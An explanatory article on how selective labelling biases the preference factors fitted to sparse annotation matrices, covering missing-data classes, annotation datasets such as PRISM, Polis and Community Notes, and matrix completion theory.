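# How selective labelling distorts the preference factors learned from sparse annotation data

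## What does a sparse annotation matrix record, and what is a preference factor?

Language model developers, social media platforms and opinion researchers collect large numbers of human judgements, such as ratings of chatbot answers, votes on whether a fact-checking note is helpful, and agreement with political statements. The people who judge are called annotators, and the things they judge are called items. Disagreements between annotators often follow patterns. For example, someone who likes one frank answer tends to like others. Statistical methods developed through work on film recommendation compress these patterns into a few numerical dimensions, which analysts commonly interpret as values on which people differ.

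Hardly any project collects a judgement from every annotator on every item. Most annotators label a small share of the items, and they often choose which ones. Labelling is selective when an annotator's choice of what to label is related to the label they would give. The usual methods assume that the two are unrelated.

### The table and its gaps

The annotation matrix Y has one row per annotator and one column per item. The cell Y_ij holds annotator i's label for item j, if there is one. The mask O has the same shape, and O_ij is 1 if annotator i labelled item j and 0 if not. Labels can be ratings, but they need not be. *Birdwatch* (Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues, 2022) describes Twitter's programme for crowd-written context notes, where a cell holds 1 for "helpful", 0 for "unhelpful" and a null if the rater gave no rating. By the paper's counts, about 0.14% of the cells had a rating.

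The table covers four annotators and four chatbot answers, rated from 1 to 5. One answer takes a blunt stand on a political question, another hedges on the same question, a third converts some units correctly, and the last is a garbled summary. Bold numbers are ratings the annotators gave, and plain numbers are ratings they would have given to the answers they didn't label, which no analyst has.

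| | Blunt answer | Hedged answer | Unit conversion | Garbled summary | Average | Position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | **4** | 2 | **4** | 2 | 3 | +1 |
| Ben | **5** | 3 | 5 | **3** | 4 | +1 |
| Carla | 2 | **4** | **4** | 2 | 3 | −1 |
| Dev | 1 | **3** | 3 | **1** | 2 | −1 |
| Average | 3 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 3 | |
| Loading | +1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | | |

Ana's row of the mask is 1, 0, 1, 0 and Dev's is 0, 1, 0, 1. The mask is one outcome of a random process, and the propensity p_ij is the probability that annotator i labels item j. Suppose each annotator has a 90% chance of labelling the political answer they agree with, a 10% chance of labelling the other political answer, and a 50% chance of labelling each of the remaining two. Every annotator then labels two items on average, and no mask is more likely than the one in the table.

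All these propensities are above zero, which is called positivity. *Recommendations as Treatments* (Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2016) assumes positivity in its correction of film ratings, so that any cell could be observed. If the 10% were 0%, the project would never record what Ana thinks of the hedged answer, however long it ran.

### Positions and loadings

The factor model treats each label as a sum:

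Y_ij = μ + a_i + b_j + Σ_k f_ik g_jk + ε_ij

Here μ is the overall average, a_i is how far annotator i's average lies above or below μ, and b_j is the same difference for item j. The sum runs over K preference factors. Annotator i has a position f_ik on factor k, and item j has a loading g_jk on it. Their product raises the label when their signs agree and lowers it when they differ. The last term is noise, since the same person might answer differently next week.

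The small table has one factor and no noise, so its cells are easy to check. Ben's label for the blunt answer is 3 + 1 + 0 + (1 × 1) = 5. Dev's label for the hedged answer is 3 − 1 + 0 + (−1 × −1) = 3. The Birdwatch model has the same form, with K = 1. Its designers wanted to estimate b_j, the helpfulness of a note after accounting for the rater's viewpoint. They used one factor because adding a second reduced the error on held-out ratings only from 0.076 to 0.073.

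The rank of a matrix is the number of independent factors needed to reproduce it. Subtracting the row and column averages from the small table leaves one column of (+1, +1, −1, −1), a second column with the signs reversed, and two columns of zeros. Every column is a multiple of the first, so the rank is 1. The raw table has rank 3, because the row averages and the column averages each add one. The "number of value dimensions" normally means the rank after the averages are subtracted, but published models differ on this, which matters when comparing their counts.

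Matrix completion estimates a matrix's empty cells by assuming that its rank is low. According to *Imputation and low-rank estimation with Missing Not At Random data* (Sportisse, Boyer and Josse, 2018), this assumption is reasonable when the individuals fall into a limited number of profiles or when the columns depend on one another. Opinion data plausibly meet both conditions. In language processing, *Annotation Imputation to Individualize Predictions* (2023) used matrix factorisation, among other methods, to fill in the labels that annotators had not given.

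Labels only partly determine the factors. Suppose one factor is caution and the other is brevity. An annotator at position (1, 0) and an answer with loadings (1, 1) then have a dot product of 1. Rotating both axes by 45 degrees moves the annotator to (0.71, 0.71) and the answer to (0, 1.41), but their dot product is still 1. The same holds for every annotator and every answer, so even unlimited labels could not distinguish between the two pairs of axes. The new axes have different meanings, though, because each mixes caution with brevity.

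Rotation is the most limited form of this freedom. Without further constraints, an analyst may multiply the loadings by any invertible K × K matrix R and the positions by its inverse, which can stretch and skew the axes as well as turn them. Even a single factor can change its sign and scale. Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* that a suitable R can give the similarity between a learned axis and a concept such as "helpfulness" any value at all without changing any prediction. The data can determine the subspace in which the axes lie (a plane or its higher-dimensional equivalent). Analysts use conventions to pick axes within it, such as Varimax, which favours axes on which loadings are either large or close to zero. The analyst chooses both the convention and the names of the axes, so a name such as "the caution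 dimension" is an interpretation of one direction in the subspace.

### When the loadings come from text

Language models raise a difficulty that films do not. A catalogue contains a fixed number of films, each with many ratings, whereas the possible prompts and answers are practically endless and most of them will never receive a label. A separate loading for every item is out of the question. Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, therefore compute the loadings from the text itself. In the notation of Eldagla and colleagues, the reward that person u attaches to answer y to prompt x is

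r_u(x, y) = e(x, y)ᵀ V w_u

where e(x, y) is an embedding, the list of d numbers by which an existing model represents the text. The matrix V has d rows and K columns, and everyone shares it. The weight vector w_u has K entries and belongs to one person. So Vᵀe(x, y) plays the part of the item's loadings and w_u that of the annotator's position. An answer that nobody has ever rated still gets loadings, through a map fitted on the answers that somebody did rate.

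The embedding does not necessarily solve the problem of sparse columns. Eldagla and colleagues worked with d = 4,096. If a project has 2,000 items and their embeddings are linearly independent, some V can reproduce any loadings on those items, so only penalties in the fitting constrain the loadings. In Eldagla and colleagues' tests on one real dataset, LoRe reached 99.5% accuracy on its training comparisons and 61% on held-out ones.

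Annotators of language models mostly choose between two answers instead of rating one. The Bradley–Terry model converts a difference in reward into a probability of choice:

P(u prefers y⁺ to y⁻) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r_u(x, y⁺) − r_u(x, y⁻)]))

If two answers have equal rewards, a person chooses each 50% of the time. If the rewards differ, the person chooses the higher one 73% of the time for a difference of one point and 88% for two points. If the ratings in the small table were rewards, Ana would choose the blunt answer over the hedged one 88% of the time. Ben would too, because the extra point he gives every answer cancels in the subtraction. Carla and Dev would choose it 12% of the time. With the embedding model, the probability depends only on the difference between the two embeddings. A cell of the annotation matrix now corresponds to a person and a pair of answers.

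The constraints on the weights affect what they mean. Bose and colleagues require each person's weights to be non-negative and sum to one. With a single column in V, everyone then has the same preferences, so representing both people who like something and people who dislike it takes two columns pointing in opposite directions. Eldagla and colleagues allow negative weights, so one column is enough. The same disagreement can therefore count as one dimension or two, depending on the method. When Eldagla and colleagues used synthetic annotators whose preferences they had set, their method predicted 89.0% of held-out choices with K = 1, and LoRe predicted 88.8% with K = 2.

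They also split w_u into a part that the population shares and a personal deviation. The shared part serves the same purpose as the item averages b_j, so any difference in people's values would have to appear in the deviation.

The other choice is how much weight to give each person. Bose and colleagues average the error within each person first, so everyone has equal weight. Eldagla and colleagues pool all the comparisons, which gives prolific annotators more influence over the shared basis. If prolific annotators have a different outlook from the rest, the two procedures can learn different factors from the same labels.

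### Why a cell is empty

A zero in the mask can have several causes. Often the annotator chose other items. Wojcik and colleagues report that a large majority of Birdwatch ratings are of notes that contributors came across during ordinary use of Twitter, so an author's followers were more likely to rate notes on that author's posts. Marlin, Roweis and Zemel, in *Unsupervised Learning with Non-Ignorable Missing Data*, suspected that people who are free to choose mainly rate things they like, and perhaps a few they strongly dislike.

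An entry can also be missing because the platform routed the item to someone else. *Crowdsourcing via Annotator Co-occurrence Imputation and Provable Symmetric Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (2021) considers projects in which the requester can assign particular items to chosen annotators. Routing helps because the people running the project know its propensities. But it can still do harm, since a feed that shows people what they are predicted to like leaves much the same gaps as people choosing for themselves, and an outside analyst who receives only the labels cannot correct for them.

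Finally, the annotator may have seen the item and skipped it out of boredom, uncertainty or reluctance to answer. Sportisse and colleagues give the example of survey questions about income, which rich respondents are less willing to answer.

The propensity p_ij is the product of the probabilities of these steps. If a platform shows each annotator 200 of 2,000 items, and the annotator opens 50 of those and labels 40, the average p_ij is 0.10 × 0.25 × 0.80 = 0.02. The mask records a zero both for an item that never appeared on the screen and for one that the annotator read and abandoned, so the two cases can't be distinguished unless the project kept a log of what it showed.

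Whether the gaps do harm depends on why the labels are missing. Rubin (1976), in *Inference and Missing Data*, worked out when an analyst may ignore the process behind the gaps, and statisticians have sorted missing data into three classes ever since. The name for the most benign class came later; Rubin wrote of data "observed at random" instead, as Seaman, Galati and colleagues (2013) point out in *What Is Meant by "Missing at Random"?*. Y_obs denotes the labels that exist and Y_mis those that do not.

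- **Missing completely at random (MCAR):** P(O | Y) = P(O). Whether a cell has a label is unrelated to any label or trait. A lottery draws 40 items for each annotator, and everyone labels all 40.
- **Missing at random (MAR):** P(O | Y) = P(O | Y_obs). The gaps depend only on data that the project has. Every annotator starts with the same ten items, and those who rate the blunt answers highly receive more political items afterwards.
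- **Missing not at random (MNAR):** the gaps still depend on Y_mis, or on unrecorded traits, after one takes the observed data into account. Annotators browse a list and open whatever touches on causes they care about, and nobody has recorded what those causes are.

"Missing at random" is a poor name, since the gaps in the second example are anything but haphazard. The reason this class is nevertheless manageable takes one line of algebra. The probability of the data in hand, labels and mask together, is

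P(Y_obs, O) = ∫ P(O | Y_obs, Y_mis) P(Y_obs, Y_mis) dY_mis

Under MAR, the first term under the integral does not depend on Y_mis, so it moves outside. The remaining integral is the ordinary probability of the observed labels, and maximising it gives the same factors as maximising the full expression. Under MNAR, the term must stay inside, and an analyst who drops it maximises the wrong function. Rubin's result for MAR holds only if the method is Bayesian or rests directly on the likelihood, and the parameters of the labelling process are distinct from those of the labels. It does not cover plain averages over the filled cells, or a factor model whose user has discarded the ten opening items on which the routing depended.

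The terms MCAR, MAR and MNAR vary in meaning between fields. Agarwal, Dahleh and colleagues (2021) note in *Causal Matrix Completion* that writers on matrix completion use them inconsistently, and that many apply MNAR to what Rubin would call MAR. MCAR is also a stronger condition in that literature, requiring every cell to have the same propensity and to fill independently of every other. A queue that always serves the items with the fewest labels violates this condition. Yet if nothing else decides who labels what, the gaps are unrelated to anyone's opinion, and Seaman and colleagues would count them as MCAR. Agarwal and colleagues classify dependence on latent traits as MNAR, as when someone who hates horror films never watches one. This is the case to worry about in the study of values, because the trait that leads people to certain items may be the one the factor is supposed to measure.

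### A project with 2% of its cells filled

A project might have 1,500 annotators who each label 40 of 2,000 items. The matrix then has 3 million cells, of which 60,000 (2%) are filled, and the average item has 30 labels. If the project assigns items at random, two annotators share an average of 40 × 40 / 2,000 = 0.8 items, and about 44% of pairs share none. Comparing the annotators in such a pair requires labels from other annotators. Even with random assignment, whether 60,000 labels are enough depends on the rank and the noise.

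In a second project, the annotators belong to two camps of 750, and each camp labels items only from its own half of the set. The matrix is still 2% full and the average item still has 30 labels, but two annotators from the same camp share 1.6 items on average, and two from opposite camps share none. Datasets are usually summarised by the number of annotators and the number of labels per item, and both are the same for the two projects.

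The small table is a miniature of the second project, apart from its two neutral items. An analyst who has only the eight bold labels can reproduce them all without a preference factor by giving the garbled summary a 2 and the other three answers a 4, then adding a point for Ben and subtracting one for Dev. On this account, the four annotators differ only in leniency, not in values. But it predicts that Ana would give the hedged answer a 4, when she would give it a 2, and its predictions for all four empty political cells are two points too high. The labels don't show the division between Ana and Ben on one side and Carla and Dev on the other, but the mask does, because each pair labelled a different political answer. In other datasets, a pattern in the mask may be mistaken for a difference of opinion that the annotators don't have. When a method returns a handful of factors from a matrix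 that is 98% empty, those factors may therefore reflect who labelled what rather than people's values.

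## Who labels what in real annotation data?

Testing whether people's opinions affect what they label requires labels they would not otherwise have given, which ordinary datasets don't contain. In 2006, researchers at Yahoo! and the University of Toronto collected some such labels from listeners of an internet radio service, and recommendation researchers were still testing methods on the data in 2024.

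### Chosen songs and assigned songs

The service, LaunchCast, played each listener a personal stream of songs. Listeners could give the current song one to five stars, and their ratings influenced what the service played later. Marlin, Zemel and colleagues invited US listeners to fill in a questionnaire and then rate ten songs, as they describe in *Collaborative Filtering and the Missing at Random Assumption* (2012, first published in 2007). Each person's ten songs were drawn at random from a fixed set of 1,000, so neither the listener's taste nor the service's recommendations influenced the selection.

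The study had 35,786 participants. The main comparison covers the 5,400 who had already rated at least ten of the 1,000 songs during normal listening. These people rated both songs they chose and songs assigned to them at random. Four- and five-star ratings were many times less common for the assigned songs. In about 1,700 cases, a participant had rated the same song both before and during the study, and the two ratings agreed well, so the study setting doesn't seem to have made people harsher.

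A gap like this can arise even if nobody's opinion affects what they rate. Huang, Oosterhuis and colleagues (2024) point out in *Going Beyond Popularity and Positivity Bias* that it also appears when popular items happen to be better liked. Suppose every listener would give one song 5 stars and another 2, and has a 40% chance of rating the first and a 10% chance of rating the second. The chosen ratings then average (0.4 × 5 + 0.1 × 2) / 0.5 = 4.4, against 3.5 for assigned ratings, although the chance of rating a song depends only on the song.

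Comparing the ratings song by song rules out this explanation, because a song's popularity cannot distort the ratings of that same song. For each song, Marlin and colleagues measured how far the chosen ratings differed from the assigned ones, using the symmetrised Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for identical distributions. The median was 0.875 bits. Two audiences would differ by about that much (0.86 bits) if 60% of one and 23% of the other liked a song. The average song had 54 assigned ratings, and by a rough calculation, sampling noise in two sets of 54 ratings would produce only about 0.2 bits. So the people who chose to rate a song generally had a different opinion of it from participants at large.

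That still leaves open whether the gaps are MAR or MNAR. If LaunchCast plays someone more country music because they rated country songs highly, the gaps are MAR, and a model that uses each listener's full history could in principle cope with them. Marlin and colleagues concede that the difference between the two distributions is not conclusive, since MAR may hold for a richer model than the simple one behind their comparison. Their case against MAR also rests on the questionnaire, in which 64.85% of participants answered that their preferences affect whether they rate a song. The participants also estimated how often they rate a song that they hear, depending on what they think of it:

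| Opinion of the song | Rate it very often | Rate it often | Less often or never |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 77.6% | 12.5% | 10.0% |
| Don't like | 64.2% | 22.5% | 13.3% |
| Neutral | 36.5% | 26.8% | 36.7% |
| Like | 72.6% | 25.3% | 2.1% |
| Love | 93.9% | 5.5% | 0.6% |

Marlin, Zemel and colleagues (2011), in *Recommender Systems*, call the dip in the middle of the scale an apathy effect and attribute it to the design of the service. Rating songs was the only way to control what LaunchCast played, so listeners had good reason to rate songs they loved or hated and little reason to rate the rest.

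The questionnaire covers only the last step in the propensity, from hearing a song to rating it, while the comparison of ratings covers all the steps. Participants said they rated hated songs about as readily as songs they liked, so this last step alone should leave plenty of one-star ratings in the chosen set. The surplus of high ratings there probably comes largely from the station, which listeners had trained to play what they enjoyed. The answers are also self-reports from volunteers who had each already rated at least ten of the songs, so they describe active raters rather than the average listener.

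The Yahoo! data are also uneven in how many ratings each listener gave and each song received. *Matrix Completion under Low-Rank Missing Mechanism* (2018) analyses a version with 15,400 listeners and 1,000 songs, in which 2.4% of the possible ratings are present. Each listener rated between 1% and 65% of the songs, and each song was rated by between 0.4% and 36% of the listeners. These percentages don't measure opinions. They vary because some people rate more than others and some songs get more airtime.

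How well the result applies to other data depends on why people label. Marlin and colleagues expect users' opinions of an item to have some effect on whether they rate it wherever they can choose what to rate, but they expect the form of this effect to depend on the incentives. A volunteer who is browsing has a reason to skip answers that don't interest them, unlike someone paid to score every answer on the screen.

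### Blocks in the mask

Most projects have no randomly assigned labels to compare with, but they always have the complete mask, the record of who labelled what. In *Missing Not at Random in Matrix Completion* (2019), Ma and Chen examined the masks of two recommendation datasets, MovieLens-100k (film ratings) and Coat (coat ratings), without using the ratings themselves. Spectral biclustering, which groups people with similar gaps and does the same for items, divided both masks into visible blocks. Certain groups of people had rated certain groups of items much more than others.

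Ma and Chen take this as a sign that the matrix of propensities has low rank. If there are two kinds of viewer and two kinds of film, for example, four probabilities determine the whole matrix, and its rank is at most 2. A mask can therefore have its own factors, which an analyst can extract in much the same way as preference factors.

Those factors may not have anything to do with values. In Ma and Chen's illustration, a person who never visits London doesn't rate London restaurants, and a vegan doesn't rate restaurants that serve only meat. Each habit leaves a block of zeros in the mask, but only the vegan's expresses a value. Some apparent blocks can also appear without groups. If each propensity is the viewer's keenness multiplied by the film's popularity, sorting the rows and columns gathers the filled cells in one corner. Ma and Chen's result shows that coverage in these datasets follows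 a pattern, but it can't show that the pattern follows people's opinions, because the analysis used no opinions.

### Conversations with chatbots

PRISM is a dataset in which 1,500 crowdworkers rated chatbot answers. According to *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), they held 8,011 conversations with language models and scored 68,371 answers, or about 46 per person. The participants wrote their own messages, so they largely decided what the answers were about.

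Normally, only the participant who wrote a message sees the answers to it. If every answer counts as an item, each column of the annotation matrix has one filled cell out of 1,500, or 0.07%, and no two participants share an item. Recruiting more people wouldn't help, because their answers would add new columns without filling the existing ones. To compare two participants, an analyst has to rely on similarities between the texts they scored. The embedding models of Bose and colleagues and of Eldagla and colleagues, who fitted factors to both PRISM and the Community Alignment dataset, work this way.

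*PRISM-X* (2026), a later study that uses the PRISM data, explains that the model with the highest score in the first turn stayed for the rest of the conversation, and the participant scored two more of its answers at each later turn. Conversations averaged 3.4 turns. By arithmetic, an average conversation had 8.5 scored answers, 4.8 of them from the model the participant had already scored highest. This selection depends on a recorded score, so it is MAR as long as the analyst keeps the first-turn scores in the statistical model.

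The choice of subject is different because participants make it before there is any score. It is easier to account for in PRISM than in most datasets, because participants first completed a survey in which they described their values in their own words and wrote a short "constitution" for how an AI should behave. An analyst can treat the choice as MAR to the extent that these answers explain it, but whatever they don't explain may be MNAR. The design lets values decide what people label, but the counts don't show how often they do, since a question about abortion may come from someone with firm convictions or from someone writing an essay.

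Community Alignment, a more recent dataset of the same type, has much more overlap. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) presents it as the first preference dataset in which annotators share prompts, with 2,582 prompts that at least ten people annotated. Ten people form 45 pairs, so two people judged answers to the same prompt in at least 116,000 cases. The median annotator completed 26 conversations, compared with 6 in PRISM. But even if each of the 26 began with a different shared prompt, the median annotator covered only 1% of the 2,582.

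Ten people seldom type the same question, so the project presumably supplied the shared prompts. This removes one source of selection if the project also assigned the prompts to annotators. If annotators picked from a menu, those who cared about immigration might have chosen the prompts about it, and the overlap statistics would look just as good.

Community Alignment also changed which answers annotators could compare. It found that language models tend to give similar answers by default, which makes it hard to learn how people's preferences differ. It therefore generated the candidates by negatively correlated sampling, a procedure meant to make the answers in a set less alike. If the models never produce a certain kind of answer, that kind has no column in the annotation matrix, so statistics about empty cells can't reveal that it is missing.

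### Votes in online consultations

Polis is open-source software that governments and local organisations use in public consultations to find out where people agree. Participants submit short comments and vote on other people's comments. *Representation with Incomplete Votes* (Halpern, Kehne and colleagues, 2022) reports that the average participant in a Taiwanese consultation on ridesharing voted on 10.57 of 197 comments, or about 5%.

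A table in the same paper gives simulated, not measured, figures for the share of comments each voter votes on, ranging from 1% to 65%. Halpern and colleagues assumed that every voter casts 20 votes and divided 20 by the number of comments, which ranged from 31 to 1,719. In the ridesharing consultation, 20 votes would have been almost twice the real average. The researchers first filled the gaps in the real data by matrix factorisation, so that every voter had a vote on every comment.

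Participants in Polis see one comment at a time, and the software decides which. *Comment Routing*, published by the Computational Democracy Project, the non-profit behind Polis, describes the choice as semi-random. The software weights comments by how well votes on them predict where people stand in the overall landscape of opinion, how likely they are to foster consensus, how new they are, and how often people pass on them, since frequent passes can indicate that a comment is unclear or irrelevant.

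All these criteria describe the comment, not the person about to vote. On this account, two people who join at the same moment face the same priorities, whatever they believe. Routing therefore covers the comments unevenly, but it doesn't by itself send people to comments they agree with. Participants' opinions can still affect which votes are missing, because people can pass on a comment or leave. If the first few comments annoy supporters of one side and they close the page, later comments will lack their votes.

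Routing could still influence which dimensions an analyst finds. A comment that separates the known camps counts as predictive, so it gets more votes. If a comment divides people along some other line, this may not show until many of them have voted on it. The random element and the priority for new comments counteract this tendency, and the project says that routing should adapt to earlier votes without overfitting to them. How well this works would depend on the consultation.

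Published records can also make it unclear why a label is missing. The Computational Democracy Project's *Sparse Matrix* shows every vote from a consultation in Bowling Green, Kentucky, with agreement in blue and disagreement in red. Yellow marks both passes and comments the participant did not see.

### Volunteers who rate notes

Birdwatch, the Twitter programme that Wojcik and colleagues described, is now Community Notes on X. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses the data that X published on 27 June 2025. The data contain 132,958,960 ratings of 1,869,267 notes by 1,153,498 raters. That is an average of 115 ratings per rater and 71 per note, but only 0.006% of possible rater–note pairs have a rating.

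The early Birdwatch matrix was 0.14% full, more than 20 times as dense as the later one. The number of cells is the number of raters multiplied by the number of notes, but the number of ratings depends on how much time the raters have, so the matrix tends to become emptier as a programme succeeds. If every rater in the later matrix had picked 115 notes at random, only about one pair of raters in 140 would have a note in common.

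Volunteers don't choose which notes to rate at random. Truong and colleagues cite earlier research in which contributors tended to rate notes that conflicted with their politics, and many wanted to correct their opponents. This is second-hand evidence of dependence on values, and the pattern is the opposite of that in the Yahoo! data, where people mostly rated what they liked. The tendency to rate conflicting notes may also fit Wojcik and colleagues' observation that an author's followers are more likely to rate notes on that author's posts. A politician's followers see the politician's posts, and a note disputing one is likely to conflict with their views.

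The strength of this tendency remains unclear. In their simulations, Truong and colleagues vary an index across its whole range, from 1 if everyone rates only notes from their own side, through 0 if the ratings divide equally, to −1 if everyone rates only notes from the other side. Measuring the index in the real data would require information on raters' politics from outside the programme, because any position inferred from the ratings already depends on which notes people chose to rate.

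The ratings are 59.6% "helpful", 37.4% "not helpful" and only 3.0% "somewhat helpful". The small share of middle ratings resembles the apathy effect at LaunchCast, and people with lukewarm opinions may not bother to rate. But the ratings would look the same if few people had lukewarm opinions of notes.

### The datasets side by side

The overlap figures for Yahoo!, Polis and Community Notes in the table are calculations of how many items two people would both label, on average, if everyone labelled the average number of items and chose them at random.

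| Dataset | Annotators and labels per person | Items | Cells filled | Overlap | Who chooses the item | Evidence that opinions affect the choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo! Music | 15,400 listeners, 24 ratings on average | 1,000 songs | 2.4% | 0.6 songs per pair | Station and listener; chance for the ten study songs | Song-by-song comparison and questionnaire |
| PRISM | 1,500 participants, 46 scores on average | 68,371 answers | 0.07% | Practically none | Participant, by writing the message | Design allows it; counts can't show it |
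| Community Alignment | Median of 26 conversations | At least 2,582 prompts | At most 1% for the median annotator | At least ten people on each of 2,582 prompts | Presumably the project, for shared prompts | None from the overlap figures |
| Polis (ridesharing) | 10.6 votes on average | 197 comments | 5% | 0.6 comments per pair | Software, partly at random | None from the routing rule; people can pass or leave |
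| Community Notes | 1,153,498 raters, 115 ratings on average | 1,869,267 notes | 0.006% | 0.007 notes per pair | Volunteer | Earlier studies that Truong and colleagues cite |

The share of filled cells is a poor guide to the last column. The Yahoo! matrix is hundreds of times denser than the Community Notes matrix, but it provides the clearest evidence of selection by opinion because it is the only one where the same people also rated songs they hadn't chosen. Spreading labels evenly across items wouldn't rule out selection either, as in the earlier example where two camps labelled separate halves of the items.

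## How many labels does recovery need when the gaps are random?

Most matrix completion theory deals with the easiest case, in which the labelled cells are chosen at random. Its results show how well a project can do before selection makes recovery harder. The earlier project, with 1,500 annotators, 2,000 items and 60,000 randomly assigned labels, is a convenient test case.

### Counting the unknowns

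In a matrix with m annotators, n items and rank r, each annotator has r positions and each item has r loadings, which makes r(m + n) numbers. The freedom to turn and stretch the axes makes r² of these redundant, one for each entry of the r × r matrix that transforms them, so the count of free numbers is

r(m + n) − r² = r(m + n − r)

With five factors, the project has 5 × 3,495 = 17,475 free numbers, or 3.4 labels for each. Candès and Tao (2009), in *The Power of Convex Relaxation*, point out that if there are fewer labels than free numbers, infinitely many matrices of the same rank can fit the labels exactly, no matter which cells are labelled. By this count alone, 60,000 labels could support up to 17 factors.

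Row and column averages also add free numbers, so a model with these averages and five preference factors has 20,964 in total. The small table of four annotators and four answers has 12 free numbers, seven for the averages and five for its single factor, but only eight labels. The annotators' choices of what to label hid the political division, but even eight cells chosen at random would have been too few to recover the whole table.

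Each row and column needs enough labels of its own, even when the table as a whole has more labels than free numbers. If the loadings were already known, each label from an annotator would give one equation for that annotator's five positions, and four equations would leave infinitely many solutions. The same applies to an item's five loadings if the positions are known. If the project scattered 20,000 labels over the table at random, it would have more labels than free numbers and an average of ten per item, but about 58 of the 2,000 items would have fewer than five labels, so their loadings would be undetermined.

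Random labels are slow to reach the last few items, because by then most of them fall on items that already have one. Recht (2009) notes in *A Simpler Approach to Matrix Completion* that it takes at least n log n random labels to be reasonably sure of one in every row and column, where n is the larger dimension and the logarithm is natural. For 2,000 items that is about 15,200 labels, although 2,000 would be enough if the project assigned the items in turn. This "coupon collector" effect explains why the theorems contain a logarithm. With 60,000 labels it is no longer a problem, since the chance that even one item has fewer than five is below 1 in 100,000.

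The project whose two camps label separate halves of the items also passes both tests, but no method could fill in the labels each camp would give the other's half. Recovery therefore depends on which cells are labelled as well as how many.

### Factors carried by a few people or items

Candès and Recht (2008), in *Exact Matrix Completion via Convex Optimization*, describe a matrix with a 1 in one corner and zeros everywhere else. Someone who sees a random 90% of its cells still has a 10% chance of seeing only zeros, and would then have no reason to think the matrix contains anything else. With 2% of the cells, as in the 60,000-label project, the chance of missing the 1 is 98%. Counting the free numbers wouldn't reveal this problem, since a rank-1 matrix the size of that project's has only 3,499.

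The same problem arises if only one row is non-zero, as when a single annotator has tastes that nobody else shares. According to *Matrix Completion With Noise* (2009), even a random sample of 95% of the cells will very probably miss part of that row. Everyone else's labels don't help fill in the missing cells.

Coherence measures how far a matrix has this problem. For the annotators, Candès and Recht's definition amounts to

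μ = (m / r) × max_i h_i

where h_i is the share of the factors that rests on annotator i. Formally, it is the squared length of the projection of that annotator's unit vector onto the r-dimensional space of positions. The shares lie between 0 and 1 and sum to r. If they are all equal, μ is 1, the lowest possible value. If one annotator has a factor to themselves, μ reaches its maximum of m/r. The definition for items is the same, with loadings in place of positions, and the theorems need both values to be low.

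For a single factor, h_i is the annotator's squared position divided by the sum of everyone's squared positions. Two camps of 750 annotators each, one at +1 and the other at −1, therefore have a coherence of 1. If only 15 of the 1,500 annotators have nonzero positions, all equally far from zero, the coherence is 1,500 / 15 = 100. Those 15 people supply 600 labels, and about 74% of the items have no label from any of them. No method can find those items' loadings on this factor, even though the gaps are random.

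Candès and Tao prove that this limit is general. For an n × n matrix with coherence μ₀, any method needs on the order of μ₀ n r log n random labels to succeed on every matrix of that kind. The worst case in their proof is a matrix made of separate blocks. Suppose, for example, that the five factors concern five topics, each of which has 400 items and divides its own group of 300 annotators, while everyone else is neutral. The average item has only six labels from the people who disagree about it, and about five of the 2,000 items have none, so exact recovery fails even though the coherence is 1. An analyst who only wants to know what the five factors are could do without those five items, so the theorems set a higher standard than most projects need.

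### Why the nuclear norm finds low-rank matrices

Even if only one low-rank matrix fits the labels, searching directly for the matrix of lowest rank is infeasible at realistic sizes. Candès and Recht report that all known exact algorithms take time doubly exponential in the size of the matrix.

Their alternative is to pick the matrix with the smallest nuclear norm among those that agree with the labels. Any matrix is a sum of layers, each of which multiplies a pattern across annotators by a pattern across items, and a layer's singular value is its size. The rank is the number of nonzero singular values, and the nuclear norm is their sum. The nuclear norm is convex, so an algorithm that keeps moving downhill cannot get stuck in a local minimum that isn't the global one. Minimising it also tends to produce a matrix of low rank, because minimisation tends to end at corners or low-dimensional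 faces, and the corners of the set of matrices with a nuclear norm of at most 1 all have rank 1.

Suppose two annotators each label two items, and three of the labels are 1 while the fourth is an unknown x. The square of the nuclear norm is then 3 + x² + 2|x − 1|, which is smallest at x = 1, the only value that makes the rank 1. Now let the first annotator's labels be 1 and 2 and the second annotator's be 2 and x. The rank is 1 only if x = 4, which makes the second row twice the first. But the nuclear norm is 5 at x = 4 and 4 at x = 1, so minimizing the norm fills in a 1 and returns a matrix of rank 2. It fails because the empty cell should hold the largest value in the table. In a large table with random gaps and low coherence, no single empty cell matters that much.

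The proof for large tables considers a rival matrix M + H that has the same labels as the true matrix M. H must be zero in every labelled cell. Candès and Tao look for an auxiliary matrix Y that is zero in every empty cell, so that Y and H never overlap. Within the space of matrices that share M's row patterns or column patterns, Y has to match M with all its non-zero singular values set to 1. Outside that space, its largest singular value has to be below 1. If such a Y exists, then

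‖M + H‖\* ≥ ‖M‖\* + (1 − ‖Y⊥‖) ‖H⊥‖\*

where ‖·‖\* is the nuclear norm, ‖·‖ is the largest singular value and ⊥ marks the part outside the space. Any rival that introduces a new pattern therefore has a larger nuclear norm. A rival without one would have to alter the existing factors and still leave every label unchanged, and a second condition in the proof excludes this. Both conditions hold with high probability if the labels are random, numerous and the coherence is low, since the labelled cells are then a fair sample of every factor.

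### The recovery theorems

The three main theorems assume that the matrix has rank exactly r, the labels contain no noise, and the labelled cells are drawn uniformly at random. In the table, n is the larger dimension, C is an unspecified constant, and β is a number above 1 that raises the probability of success.

| Theorem | Sufficient number of labels | Conditions on the factors |
|---|---|---|
| Candès and Recht | C μ₀ n^(6/5) r β log n | Coherence at most μ₀; no large entry in the product of the patterns; r at most n^(1/5)/μ₀ |
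| Candès and Tao | C μ² n r (log n)⁶ | "Strong incoherence" with parameter μ, which also limits how alike any two annotators or items are |
| Recht | 32 max(μ₁², μ₀) r (m + n) β (log 2n)² | Coherence at most μ₀; no entry in the product of the patterns above μ₁√(r/mn) |

With 2,000 items, Candès and Recht's limit on the rank allows at most four factors. Their bound for higher ranks has the number of labels growing with n^(5/4). Candès and Tao replaced the extra power of n with logarithms, which greatly improves the bound as n tends to infinity. At n = 2,000, however, (log n)⁶ is about 193,000, while n^(1/5) is 4.6. Unless the constants differ enormously, the older bound is smaller for any realistic annotation project.

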